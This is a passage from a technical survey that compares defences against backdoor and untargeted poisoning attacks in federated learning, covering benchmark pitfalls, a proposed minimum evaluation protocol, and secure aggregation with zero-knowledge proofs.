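The appendix result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attack was the version that Fang and colleagues designed to defeat Krum, and was not designed to stay within FLAME's limits on direction and length. Under other untargeted attacks, Yang and colleagues found that FLAME withstood them, while Mouri and colleagues found that it lost a great deal of accuracy.

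The conflicting results may come from an ambiguity in FLAME. The paper's text describes the filter as comparing the directions of model updates, but its algorithm computes the angles between whole models. Suppose the shared weights are (10, 0), honest clients return (11, 0) and attackers return (9, 0). The honest and malicious updates point in opposite directions, but a filter that compares models can't separate them because all the models point the same way. A group that followed the text could therefore get very different protection against attacks that reverse the honest update from a group that followed the algorithm. Nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results, but it would be easy to check.

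Norm clipping carries over more easily, because it limits how far attackers can move the model in a round, whatever their goal. It may work better against untargeted attacks when attackers are rare, because honest clients repair damage to ordinary accuracy between attacks but may never repair a backdoor on inputs they don't have. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping kept the loss of accuracy to about one point at realistic shares of attackers, while Wang and colleagues' rare-input backdoors worked despite clipping.

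A badly chosen limit can undo this protection. Nguyen and colleagues tested fixed limits on a task where the model has to recognise abnormal network traffic. With a limit of 0.5, the backdoor never worked, but accuracy on the main task also fell to 0%, so an operator who tightens the limit to stop backdoors can end up with the useless model an untargeted attacker wants. With a limit of 10, the backdoor always worked once at least 35% of the attackers' data was poisoned. Setting the limit each round to the median length of the clients' updates stopped the backdoor and kept accuracy high.

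FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates resemble each other, so how well it works can depend more on how similar the attackers' updates are than on whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost to untargeted attacks in one experiment by Mouri and colleagues. Without an attack, the models reached about 72% to 75% accuracy.

| Defence | Baruch's attack | Min-Max | XFED, weaker version | XFED, stronger version |
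|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.7 | 35.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| Median | 14.9 | 35.5 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 13.6 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 17.5 |
| FoolsGold | 3.7 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 56.0 |

FoolsGold was harmed less than Multi-Krum by Baruch's attack and Min-Max, in which the attackers coordinate and send similar updates. It did badly against the stronger version of XFED, whose attackers never communicate and each start from their own honest update. (XFED's two versions are labelled by their effect on plain averaging.) FoolsGold's performance against backdoors also depends on how similar the attackers' updates are. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it removed every attacker on the Reddit task and none on CIFAR-10.

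The robust learning rate, a backdoor defence, could help an untargeted attacker. It reverses the change to any weight when too few clients agree on the direction. Suppose the server requires a margin of at least four between the clients that would raise a weight and those that would lower it. Of eight honest clients, six would raise it and two would lower it, so without attackers the server raises it. Two attackers who vote to lower it cut the margin to two, and the server then lowers the weight even though most clients would raise it. An untargeted attacker could repeat this on every weight where honest clients are moderately divided, and heterogeneous data would produce many such weights. This argument is based on the rule rather than on a test result.

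Pruning is meant to remove backdoors, and it can't repair the damage from an untargeted attack. It removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor may depend on them. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the damage must involve neurons that those inputs activate. Retraining after pruning might repair the model, but the repair would then come from the clean training data, and an operator with enough clean data to repair the whole model would have less need of federated learning.

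Some backdoor defences also lower accuracy themselves, even when no attacker is trying to. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences on three datasets, several defences severely reduced accuracy or added a lot of computation. A defence that severely reduces accuracy is a poor candidate for protecting it, even if the defence can recognise untargeted attackers.

### Both classes in one experiment

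Comparing results from different papers is unreliable because their datasets, networks and shares of attackers differ. An experiment that runs both classes of attack on the same federation avoids this problem.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested aggregation rules against three untargeted attacks and one targeted attack, a backdoor, on a model that predicts engine faults. Each test was repeated with five random seeds. Krum cut the backdoor's success rate to about a tenth and was the only rule under which the model performed nearly as well on inputs with the trigger as on clean ones. The standard measures of fault detection on clean data stayed near normal under every rule, so they did not reveal the backdoor.

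Krum was less dependable against the untargeted attacks, even though it was designed for arbitrary bad updates. Its results varied more from seed to seed than those of the trimmed mean and median. The paper therefore recommends Krum more readily for backdoors than for untargeted attacks, the reverse of what Krum's theory would suggest.

Krum had the same average score, 23.81, and the same standard deviation, 10.01, under label flipping and under two attacks that reversed gradients and enlarged them by different amounts. It probably always selected an honest client, because selecting attackers should have produced different scores under three such different attacks. The scores probably varied between runs because each client's data gave a different model, so the result depended on which honest client Krum selected. The paper instead attributes variation of this size to Krum finding the honest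 group in some runs and selecting an attacker in others.

The test is also limited by having only four clients. Krum's original proof requires more than four clients even for one attacker. With four updates, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is identical to the median, because both average the middle two, so the experiment compared fewer distinct rules than it appears to. A larger federation might well reverse the ranking.

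*Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which uses a blockchain's consensus process as a defence, also tested a Byzantine attack and a backdoor. Most of the robust rules kept their accuracy under the Byzantine attack, while plain averaging did worse. On Fashion-MNIST, Krum and the geometric median had decent accuracy but a much higher loss than the other methods, so their models assigned less suitable probabilities to the answers. All but one of the schemes tested mitigated the backdoor. The results support some overlap in protection, though the backdoor was not a demanding test, since most schemes stopped it.

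*FL-OA* (2026), a defence in which an outside party audits the updates, covers Gaussian noise and two backdoor attacks, Neurotoxin and Focused-Flip. Its comparisons with other defences under the two backdoors use test accuracy, which a successful backdoor hardly changes. They are therefore much better evidence of protection against untargeted damage than against backdoors.

### Defences that combine several rules

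If each rule has a different weakness, a server could use several at once. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* proposes two ways to do this when the server doesn't know which attack to expect.

The first, Hybrid-R, needs a small clean dataset, 100 examples in the main experiments. In every round the server applies each rule to the updates, tests the resulting models on this data, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The other, Hybrid-NR, needs no data. The server again applies every rule, then passes the results to FreqFed, a defence that treats each update as a signal and keeps only its low frequencies. FreqFed then groups the results by direction and averages the members of the largest group.

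The experiments used 30 clients with heterogeneous data and three tasks: recognising human activities from phone sensors, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both hybrids lost well under ten points of accuracy on average across all the attacks on the two image tasks, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. None of the individual rules was as consistent. Centred clipping, for instance, failed completely on all three tasks against an attack designed to exploit momentum.

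In another of the paper's tests, half the attackers ran Neurotoxin and half ran inner-product manipulation, an untargeted attack. FreqFed withstood each attack separately but failed against the two combined because its clustering step broke down. The hybrids coped with the mixture and with attackers who switched methods between rounds. Mixing did not always help the attackers. A rule called Balance, which accepts updates close to one computed from the server's data, lost more than 40 points to Neurotoxin alone but less than 40 to either mixture. This may be because only half as many clients ran Neurotoxin in the mixtures.

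These results are convincing for ordinary accuracy but not for backdoors, because the paper measures every attack's impact, including that of targeted attacks, by the change in test accuracy. The hybrid could therefore appear to have stopped a backdoor that worked every time.

The same problem affects the paper's conclusion about DnC, a rule that finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes the clients farthest along it. On Fashion-MNIST, DnC was fairly robust to untargeted attacks when fewer than half the clients were malicious, but vulnerable to two backdoor attacks, Neurotoxin and 3DFed. The paper measured this vulnerability only as a loss of accuracy, yet presents it as evidence against a "prevailing belief" that defences against untargeted attacks also stop targeted ones. The belief is still doubtful, because Krum's selections in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues contradict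 it more directly.

Hybrid-R can also miss a backdoor, because it selects the rule with the lowest loss on the server's examples, which contain no trigger. Suppose Multi-Krum would remove a backdoor along with a few honest clients, giving a loss of 0.52, while centred clipping would keep the backdoor and those clients, giving a loss of 0.50. Hybrid-R would select centred clipping, because the backdoor doesn't raise the loss on those examples. Hybrid-NR depends on the majority of its rules instead. If most of them fail to remove the backdoor, their results will probably form the largest group.

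The paper tests its own defences against an informed attacker using a method called TrapSetter. The attackers estimate the weights that honest training would produce, search nearby for weights with especially low accuracy, and send updates that would move the average there. They then adjust the size of their updates to avoid detection. When at least 30% of clients were malicious, TrapSetter lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than other attacks did. Hybrid defences therefore remain vulnerable to untargeted attacks too, although these shares of malicious clients were very high.

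Stacking simple defences can leave a server with a working backdoor and a less accurate model. Nguyen and colleagues combined basic clustering, a fixed clipping limit and a fixed amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked 51.9% of the time, and main-task accuracy was only 60.2%. FLAME uses the same three techniques but adapts each to the updates in every round, and in the same scenario it reached 89.9% accuracy with no successful backdoors. The gain came from how the techniques were adapted to work together, so an operator can't assume that adding a backdoor defence to a robust aggregation rule will give the strengths of both.

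### The evidence by family of defence

The table lists these results alongside the most relevant ones from earlier experiments. The figures come from different set-ups, so they can't be ranked precisely.

| Family | Against untargeted attacks | Against targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Median and trimmed mean | Partial: they lost 16 to 51 points on CIFAR-10 to Min-Max and XFED (Mouri and colleagues) | Weak: neither kept the engine model's performance on triggered inputs close to normal (*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*) |
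| Krum and Multi-Krum | Partial: Multi-Krum lost about 21 points to Min-Max and 22 to XFED on CIFAR-10 (Mouri and colleagues) | Good against undisguised backdoors, with 9.4% success under Multi-Krum (Lian and colleagues); poor against disguised ones, where Krum selected only poisoned models (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Norm clipping | Good when attackers are very rare, with a loss of about one point (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Weak: backdoors succeeded 71.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 despite clipping and noise (Lian and colleagues) |
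| Similarity weighting (FoolsGold) | Good against coordinated attackers, with a loss of 4.5 points to Min-Max; poor against independent ones, with a loss of 56 to XFED (Mouri and colleagues) | Inconsistent: it removed every attacker on Reddit and none on CIFAR-10 (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Clustering, clipping and noise (FLAME) | Disputed: it lost less than one point in its designers' test (Nguyen and colleagues) but 28 to 68 in a later one (Mouri and colleagues) | Partial: backdoors succeeded 27.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 (Lian and colleagues), and 79% against attackers who adapted fully (Yang and colleagues) |
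| Trusted server data (FLTrust) | Usually good, with losses of 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 (Mouri and colleagues), but much worse in the *EnCAgg* tests | Good in the tests so far: backdoor success fell from 21.9% to 1.8% (*Federated Art Chase*) |
| Pruning | None expected, because the damage is in active neurons; this is reasoning, not a test | Weak: small-patch backdoors survived pruning with retraining (Lian and colleagues) |
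| Hybrids | Good on average, with losses below 10 points, though TrapSetter does more damage (*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*) | Unknown: the same paper measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether a backdoor worked |

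## How far published tests of defences can be trusted

With FLAME as the defence, an untargeted attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in one experiment and by 68 points in another. Results differ this much partly because each research team chooses its own data, attackers and measure of success. Khan and colleagues examined the same 50 papers used for the count by class of attack and found six common choices that make results misleading.

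| Pitfall | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Easy data, mainly MNIST | About 30% of papers |
| Data spread evenly across clients | About 50% |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% |
| Small federations only | Only 24% test a cross-device federation |
| Simple attacks only | About 40% |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% report results per client |

Khan and colleagues' figure for MNIST is doubtful. They write that about 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but their list has just six such papers (12%), and about 35 that use MNIST alone or with other datasets. The 30% is probably MNIST's share of all the dataset entries in the list, which is a little over a quarter.

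To see how much the pitfalls matter, they reran three defences under untargeted attacks: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover.

### Easy data and slow training

With 20% malicious clients, Fang and colleagues' 2020 attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than one point on MNIST (other figures in the paper imply two) but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. A team that used only MNIST would have reported almost complete protection. FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even with slight noise in the data, but missed every attacker on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates lie close together when the task is easy, so a harmful update is easy to spot.

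But MNIST is sometimes the harder dataset to defend. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences and plain averaging against eight untargeted and seven targeted attacks. Under the Min-Max attack, average accuracy fell from 95% to 60% on MNIST, but only from 71% to 66% on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the damage on MNIST came from runs with uneven data, where accuracy was 28% or 35% depending on the training algorithm, compared with 87% or 91% with even data. Results on MNIST, good or bad, are therefore a poor guide to results on other datasets.

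Unlike the other pitfalls, a slow training algorithm can make a defence look worse than it is. In the original FedRecover experiments, clients sent single gradients for 2,000 rounds, and Fang's attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues switched to Federated Averaging, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds. The attackers had a fortieth as many rounds in which to do damage, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

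### How uneven data change the results

Researchers often split a standard dataset among simulated clients, and how they split it matters as much as whether they call the result non-IID. Fang and colleagues divide the clients into as many groups as there are classes and give each group extra examples of one class. The groups differ, but clients within a group hold almost the same mix. Another method draws each client's mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the mixes are. With a small $\alpha$, a few classes dominate each client's data, and some classes may be missing. Khan and colleagues found that the Dirichlet method resembles real federated data more closely, because the clients also hold very different amounts of data.

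They compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, with the trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients.

| Split | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Fang's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, mildly uneven | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, very uneven | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 86% | 59% |

The defence lost nine points under the most uneven group split and 27 under the most uneven Dirichlet split. Each client in a group has nearly the same data as several others, so honest updates form clusters, whereas under a Dirichlet split they scatter.

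Uneven data also weaken defences against targeted attacks. The next table gives averages from tests on MNIST by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. Clients trained for several passes in each round, and a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$ produced the uneven data.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, even data | Same, uneven data | Success of targeted attacks, even data | Same, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
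| Plain average | 75.1% | 56.5% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.5% | 47.0% | 19.0% | 54.6% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 58.5% | 55.7% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 21.0% | 13.8% |

Uneven data made malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. Multi-Krum's advantage over plain averaging shrank from 72 points to 21, and FLAME's from 85 to 35. The targeted attacks themselves didn't get stronger, since their success against plain averaging fell. Only FLTrust remained effective in every column, helped by clean server data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

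### Scale, attack strength and who bears the damage

Tests on small federations miss two practical problems. FLDetector and FedRecover both need a history of each client's updates, which makes them unsuitable for phones. Storing that history also takes space, and Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB for 1,000 rounds on MNIST, a small task. In one test, FedRecover rebuilt a model to about 76% accuracy, while training a new model from scratch with the same amount of communication reached about 80%. Comparing FedRecover only with the poisoned model would have made it look worthwhile. Tests on small federations can also exaggerate the danger of poisoning, as the Stack Overflow experiment with few attackers showed.

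Testing a defence only against simple attacks is a serious mistake if a smarter attacker can exploit a weakness in it, as the adaptive attack on FLDetector did. But simple attacks can do more damage than sophisticated ones. In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, random noise lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 50%, while Baruch's subtler attack lowered it by only one percentage point. Some defences have no good way to remove large, crude updates, so a test needs both kinds of attack.

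Overall accuracy can also hide which clients or classes an attack harms. On FEMNIST, Fang's attack reduced the trimmed mean's overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%. To show the same problem with classes, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class but one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, better than the 43% measured with balanced classes. But the average accuracy per class was only 27%, because accuracy was 64% on the large class and much lower on the rest.

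### What BackFed found about backdoors

*BackFed* covers backdoors, which Khan and colleagues left out of their reruns. Its code base includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. The main CIFAR-10 test has 100 clients with uneven data, ten of them malicious, and the server draws ten clients at random in each round. The test starts from a model already trained for 2,000 rounds, and each defence then runs for 300 rounds to settle before the attack begins. For the next 300 rounds, each selected malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every batch. Another 300 rounds without attacks show how long the backdoor lasts.

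Some published attacks relied on faulty code. Most implementations added the trigger after the image had been rescaled, although a real attacker has to add it before. The code for A3FL, which optimises its trigger during training, allowed pixel values that no image can have. The attack became much weaker once *BackFed* corrected this. The code for Neurotoxin used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

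Other attacks worked only under favourable conditions. In the original DBA experiments, all the attackers took part in the same rounds. When the server drew clients at random, DBA's split trigger succeeded 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, compared with 58% for a complete trigger of the same size. On FEMNIST the rates were 0.2% and 65%. DBA improved when the attackers could take part in the same rounds. The results of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making backdoors last longer, depended on whether the attackers shared one dataset.

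The attackers' pattern of participation affected defences even more. The next table shows the success of a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, first when the attackers enlarge their updates and attack in a single round, then when they send ordinary-sized updates whenever the server selects them.

| Defence | Single round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
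| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 86.5% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |

A team that tested only the single-round attack would recommend clipping or the trimmed mean and reject Krum, while a team that tested only the repeated attack would prefer Krum. Clipping and trimming easily counter enlarged updates, but those updates resemble one another, which makes Krum more likely to select them.

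FLAME did much worse than its original paper reported. In rounds with attackers, it removed only 11.5% of the malicious updates that carried the fixed trigger, and 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. If it had removed updates at random, about 15% of them would have been malicious, because those rounds had one or two attackers on average. The backdoor succeeded 84% of the time, more often than with no defence.

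Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10, catching about 83% of malicious updates, but the server knew how many malicious updates each round contained. On FEMNIST, it caught only 26% of malicious updates with a fixed trigger. IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its triggers, reached 100% success on CIFAR-10 against every defence except the robust learning rate, which limited its success to 61%.

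*BackFed* recommends a server learning rate of 0.4 to 0.6, but its benchmark uses 0.1 for every defence that has such a rate. At 0.1, a backdoor takes hold more slowly than at higher rates, but honest clients also take longer to erase it once the attack stops. This could partly explain why the trimmed mean looked worse than plain averaging. The backdoor was stronger under the trimmed mean but lasted only 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 under plain averaging, which is the pattern a higher rate would produce.

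*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) found that honest clients' training settings affect both how often backdoors succeed and how well defences work. It recommends that researchers let attackers adapt their own settings to those of the honest clients. Its experiments cover only image classification, but they are reason enough to distrust a comparison that tests each defence with different client settings.

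*BackFed* favours sampling attackers at random as the most realistic choice. That is sensible for phones, but dishonest banks in a small federation could coordinate, much as attackers were assumed to in the DBA experiments.

### Why one measure cannot cover both classes

An accuracy test can rank defences against backdoors in the wrong order. Across the seven targeted attacks that Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran on MNIST, norm clipping had higher average accuracy than Bulyan (91.5% compared with 87.5%). But the attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time under clipping and 27.8% under Bulyan.

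A low attack success rate can be misleading without accuracy figures, because a model that has learned little may not have learned the backdoor either. In the *BackFed* tests, the robust learning rate kept the success rates of three of five backdoors on CIFAR-10 below 25% at the end of the attack. But in *BackFed*'s tests without attackers, apparently on the same dataset, a model trained with this defence reached only 27.9% accuracy and one trained with FoolsGold reached 10.2%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tests backdoor defences for network intrusion detection, reports low attack success on one dataset even without a defence and attributes it to a weak classifier.

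A trigger may also fool a clean model. IBA's triggers succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. A final success rate of 60% would then be no evidence of a backdoor, so a test has to measure how often the same triggers succeed on a clean model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues combine accuracy and attack success in one score for targeted attacks:

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

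The score adds the fraction of the clean model's accuracy that a model keeps to 1 minus the attack success rate, so the best possible score is normally 2. A model that keeps all its accuracy but always gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the clean model was 97% accurate, a ten-class model that guesses at random scores about 0.10 + 1 − 0.10, which is also 1. An operator would respond to these two failures very differently, so accuracy and attack success rate should be reported separately.

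A high detection rate can also be misleading. In the *BackFed* tests, the detector BackdoorIndicator caught 99% of the malicious updates in one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 99% of updates in rounds with no attackers.

### A minimum test for comparing defences

A fair comparison has to test every defence on the same federations and against both targeted and untargeted attacks. The test proposed below combines these lessons with the realistic shares of attackers discussed earlier.

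| Part | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Federations | A small one in which all clients take part every round, and a large one with random draws, such as FEMNIST divided by writer |
| Data | In the small federation, an even split and a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$, on something harder than MNIST |
| Untargeted attacks | Reversed gradients, Min-Max, and an attack designed for the defence |
| Targeted attacks | Label flipping from one class to another, a fixed trigger, a rare-input backdoor, and a backdoor designed for the defence |
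| Share of attackers | 10% and 20% in the small federation; 0.1% and 1% in the large one |
| Results without attackers | Accuracy, and the share of honest updates removed |
| Results under attack | Final accuracy overall, per class and per client; for targeted attacks, also success compared with a clean model, and how long it lasts |
| Cost | Server time, storage, extra communication, and any clean data or known honest clients |
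| Repeats | Six random seeds |

Every table of results should include plain averaging and norm clipping, since a complicated defence has to beat these simpler methods. If the server knows some honest clients or holds clean data, the test should also include a model trained only on those clients or that data. All defences should use the same server learning rate and client settings unless a method requires otherwise, and the attackers should be free to tune their own settings.

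In *When Does Trust Help?*, a difference between defences on one dataset was large and statistically significant with three random seeds but disappeared with six. Many papers use fewer than six. In the paper's harder tests, results varied by 10 to 31 points between seeds, which is more than many of the improvements reported for new defences.

Results for each class of attack should include the worst case as well as the average, because an attacker can choose the attack. Krum's average backdoor success over the five repeated attacks in *BackFed* was 34% on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who picked IBA would have succeeded every time. For untargeted attacks, the worst case is the lowest final accuracy. Using final accuracy also avoids making a defence look better by reporting its best round.

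The full test needs 270 training runs per defence, because it covers three combinations of federation and data, each with one condition without attackers and 14 with them, and repeats every condition six times. That is a lot for one new method, but Lian and colleagues ran 875 to study split triggers. Much of the software already exists. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides an open library of robust aggregation rules and configurable attacks, and can also simulate uneven data. *BackFed* supplies backdoors and runs simulated clients in parallel, which made a round with 100 clients more than seven times faster than in the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. The adaptive attacks will take the most work, because someone has to design one of each class for every new defence.

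## Where each class of attack still lacks a defence

A defence could pass every part of that test and still be unusable for a particular operator. Nearly all defences need a server, and most need that server to see each client's update, recognise clients from earlier rounds or hold clean data. Many real federations fail to meet at least one of these requirements. Their operators can usually still limit crude untargeted attacks, but have much less protection against attackers who slowly implant backdoors that affect rare inputs.

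### How secure aggregation hides updates

An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, point to attacks that reconstruct a client's private data from its gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates:

1. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for each weight. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.
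2. Each client sends the masked result, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number $q$, so that the result looks random.
3. The server adds up everything it receives, and the masks cancel.
4. If a client drops out, the others help the server remove the masks it left behind.

Suppose three clients hold updates of 3, 5 and 4, and numbers wrap around at 100. The first and second clients share the mask 40, the second and third share 25, and the first and third share 70. The first sends 3 + 40 + 70 = 113, which wraps to 13. The second sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10, which wraps to 90, and the third sends 4 − 25 − 70 = −91, which wraps to 9. The wrapped values add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the correct sum of the updates.

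If the third client is malicious and uses −20 instead of 4, the server receives 13, 90 and 85. The sum is now 88, which stands for −12, but nothing shows which client caused the change. The median of the masked numbers is meaningless, as are the distances that Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME would compute. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and doesn't stop a client from submitting a malicious update.

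### What the server can still enforce

Honest clients can clip their own updates, but an attacker who controls a client will skip that step. The server therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In RoFL, each client sends a commitment to every weight $w$ in its update:

$$(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r})$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public numbers and $r$ is the client's mask. The commitment hides $w$ and prevents the client from changing it later. Multiplying the clients' commitments adds the values inside them, so the server can still obtain the sum. The second part lets the server check that the masks cancel. Otherwise, a malicious client could corrupt the result with inconsistent masks.

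The client also proves that every weight lies within a limit. If the server limits the update's overall length, the client must prove that the squares of the weights add up to less than the square of that length limit. The second proof isn't enough on its own because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrap at 101, for example, the squares in the update (10, 1) add up to 101, which counts as 0. Limiting each weight to 3 prevents this.

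*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to any check that a client can run on its own update using public information. Each client splits its update into shares and sends one to every other client. For example, a client with the value 5 might pick the line 5 + 2x and send out its heights at x = 1 and x = 2, which are 7 and 9. Another client with the value 3 might pick 3 − x and send out 2 and 1. The recipients add their shares to get 9 and 10, and the line through those points has height 8 at x = 0, which is 5 + 3. With more attackers, EIFFeL uses curves that need more points, so that the attackers can't recover an honest client's value by pooling their shares.

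The clients use the same shares to verify one another's proofs, and the server leaves out any update whose proof fails. The guarantee requires fewer than $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ malicious clients, which allows 32 in a round of 100 but only two in a round of ten. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained an MNIST model to the same accuracy as training without poisoning, taking 2.4 seconds per round.

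The proofs used by RoFL and EIFFeL require a lot of data and computing for large models. In one RoFL test, an update of 8,192 weights required about 1.6 MB of data and 5.5 seconds of client computing time. At the same rates, the 1,663,370-weight network from the early federated learning experiments would need about 320 MB and 19 minutes per client in every round. EIFFeL's overhead also grows with the model's size, and with the square of the number of clients. Its speed tests used updates of 1,000 entries by default.

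RoFL can save work by checking only a random sample of weights after the clients have committed to them. If 100 of 10,000 weights exceed the limit and the server checks 5% of the weights, it misses all 100 only about 0.6% of the time. But if only one weight exceeds the limit, the server misses it 95% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that uses a single weight would have to be extremely sophisticated. That seems right for a backdoor, but an untargeted attacker might do damage with one enormous value. The server could notice that value in the sum of the updates, however.

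### What a size limit misses

Any update that passes the check enters the sum, even if it comes from a malicious client. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues allow this in their definition of security. Because the check is public, an attacker also knows exactly what its update has to satisfy.

Limiting the size of client updates stops the simplest backdoor attacks. Lycklama and colleagues tested one attacker among 30 clients per round on handwritten digits and among 40 on CIFAR-10. Without a limit, model replacement inserted a backdoor in one round. With a suitable limit, one-round insertion failed, even for three methods that adapt to the limit. Backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, also stayed below 10% success when the attacker took part in every round.

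For rare inputs, however, an attacker who took part in every round got its backdoor to work half the time after 75 rounds for European-style sevens and after 500 rounds for Southwest Airlines planes. Adding a small pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and raised the backdoor's success by more than 85% on digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. The attacker could also succeed by following the normal training procedure on mislabelled data instead of writing its own updates, though this often worked less well.

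Few phone users could attack in every round. An attacker would need to control about 3.3% of all clients to average one malicious client per round when each round samples 30. A dishonest hospital could easily attack in every round, so limiting the size of updates gives a group of hospitals little protection against backdoors triggered by rare inputs.

Limiting the size of client updates is nearly sufficient against untargeted attacks when attackers are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues expect. It isn't sufficient against large groups of attackers, as Yang and colleagues showed with their attack on centred clipping. Rules that compare clients might reduce the damage from large groups, but they require much heavier cryptography under secure aggregation.

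Operators can reduce the computation needed for comparisons by splitting the work between servers that don't share the data they receive. In *PRECAD* (2021), two servers check whether each client clipped its update, and the check reveals only whether the update is valid. More recent systems use a comparable split to compute similarities between hidden updates. Lycklama and colleagues object that independent servers are hard to arrange. If a phone company ran both servers, users would have to trust it not to combine their data.

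*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead has the aggregator prove that it filtered updates by cosine similarity, without publishing the updates or the number of clients it rejected. This protects clients from a server that filters dishonestly. But the aggregator has to compute the similarities, so it presumably sees the updates. *Armadillo* (2025) focuses on attackers who try to disrupt the protocol, and warns that some earlier systems have no proof that they remain private once the server adds checks on the updates. The 2025 and 2026 work makes checks more reliable, but a backdoored update that looks valid can still pass them.

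### Clients that never return

Even a server that sees every update may have no earlier updates from the same client to compare it with. If a service has a million phones and draws 50 of them in each of 500 rounds, only about one in 80 of the phones it selects will take part more than once. FoolsGold, FLDetector and momentum therefore lose the client history they depend on.

Part of the loss from untargeted attacks is unavoidable, because these attacks can cause the lasting error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for aggregation rules that keep no memory of earlier rounds. That error may still be small when few clients are attackers.

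No comparable theorem covers backdoors. Without a history of each client's updates, the server cannot notice that one client keeps pushing the same few weights. This may matter less than it seems, since FLDetector often missed every attacker even with a full history. Rules such as Multi-Krum and FLAME need no history, but they need to see each client's individual update.

Banks and hospitals take part in many training rounds. Under secure aggregation the server can't keep a record of each one's updates, but each member can compute its own running average and prove that what it sends is within a limit, so centred clipping with momentum remains possible. A phone service with secure aggregation and no clean data has far fewer options. It can limit the size of updates, add noise and test the combined model.

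### No clean data on the server

Without a trusted reference, the server needs an honest majority, and heterogeneous data limit how small its worst-case error can be. Both restrictions follow from the proofs described earlier.

The reasoning behind that limit also applies to backdoors on rare inputs. Suppose two of ten clients have pictures of an unusual vehicle that no other client has, and both label it "truck". They may be honest clients with an odd truck, or attackers mislabelling a plane. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so it produces the same model, which must be wrong in one of them. No rule that uses only updates can always learn from honest clients with rare data and also reject every attacker who mislabels such data.

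Lycklama and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that a defence against all attacks is "likely an unattainable goal", because models have to memorise unusual examples to perform well on them, and attackers exploit the same ability. The experiments don't prove this, and the truck example proves it only for inputs whose correct label the server cannot know.

Artificial triggers may be easier to defend against. A server can assume that a small sticker never changes what a picture shows, then search for stickers that change the model's answer, as Neural Cleanse does. Better searches could still improve protection, and no known theorem rules this out for small triggers.

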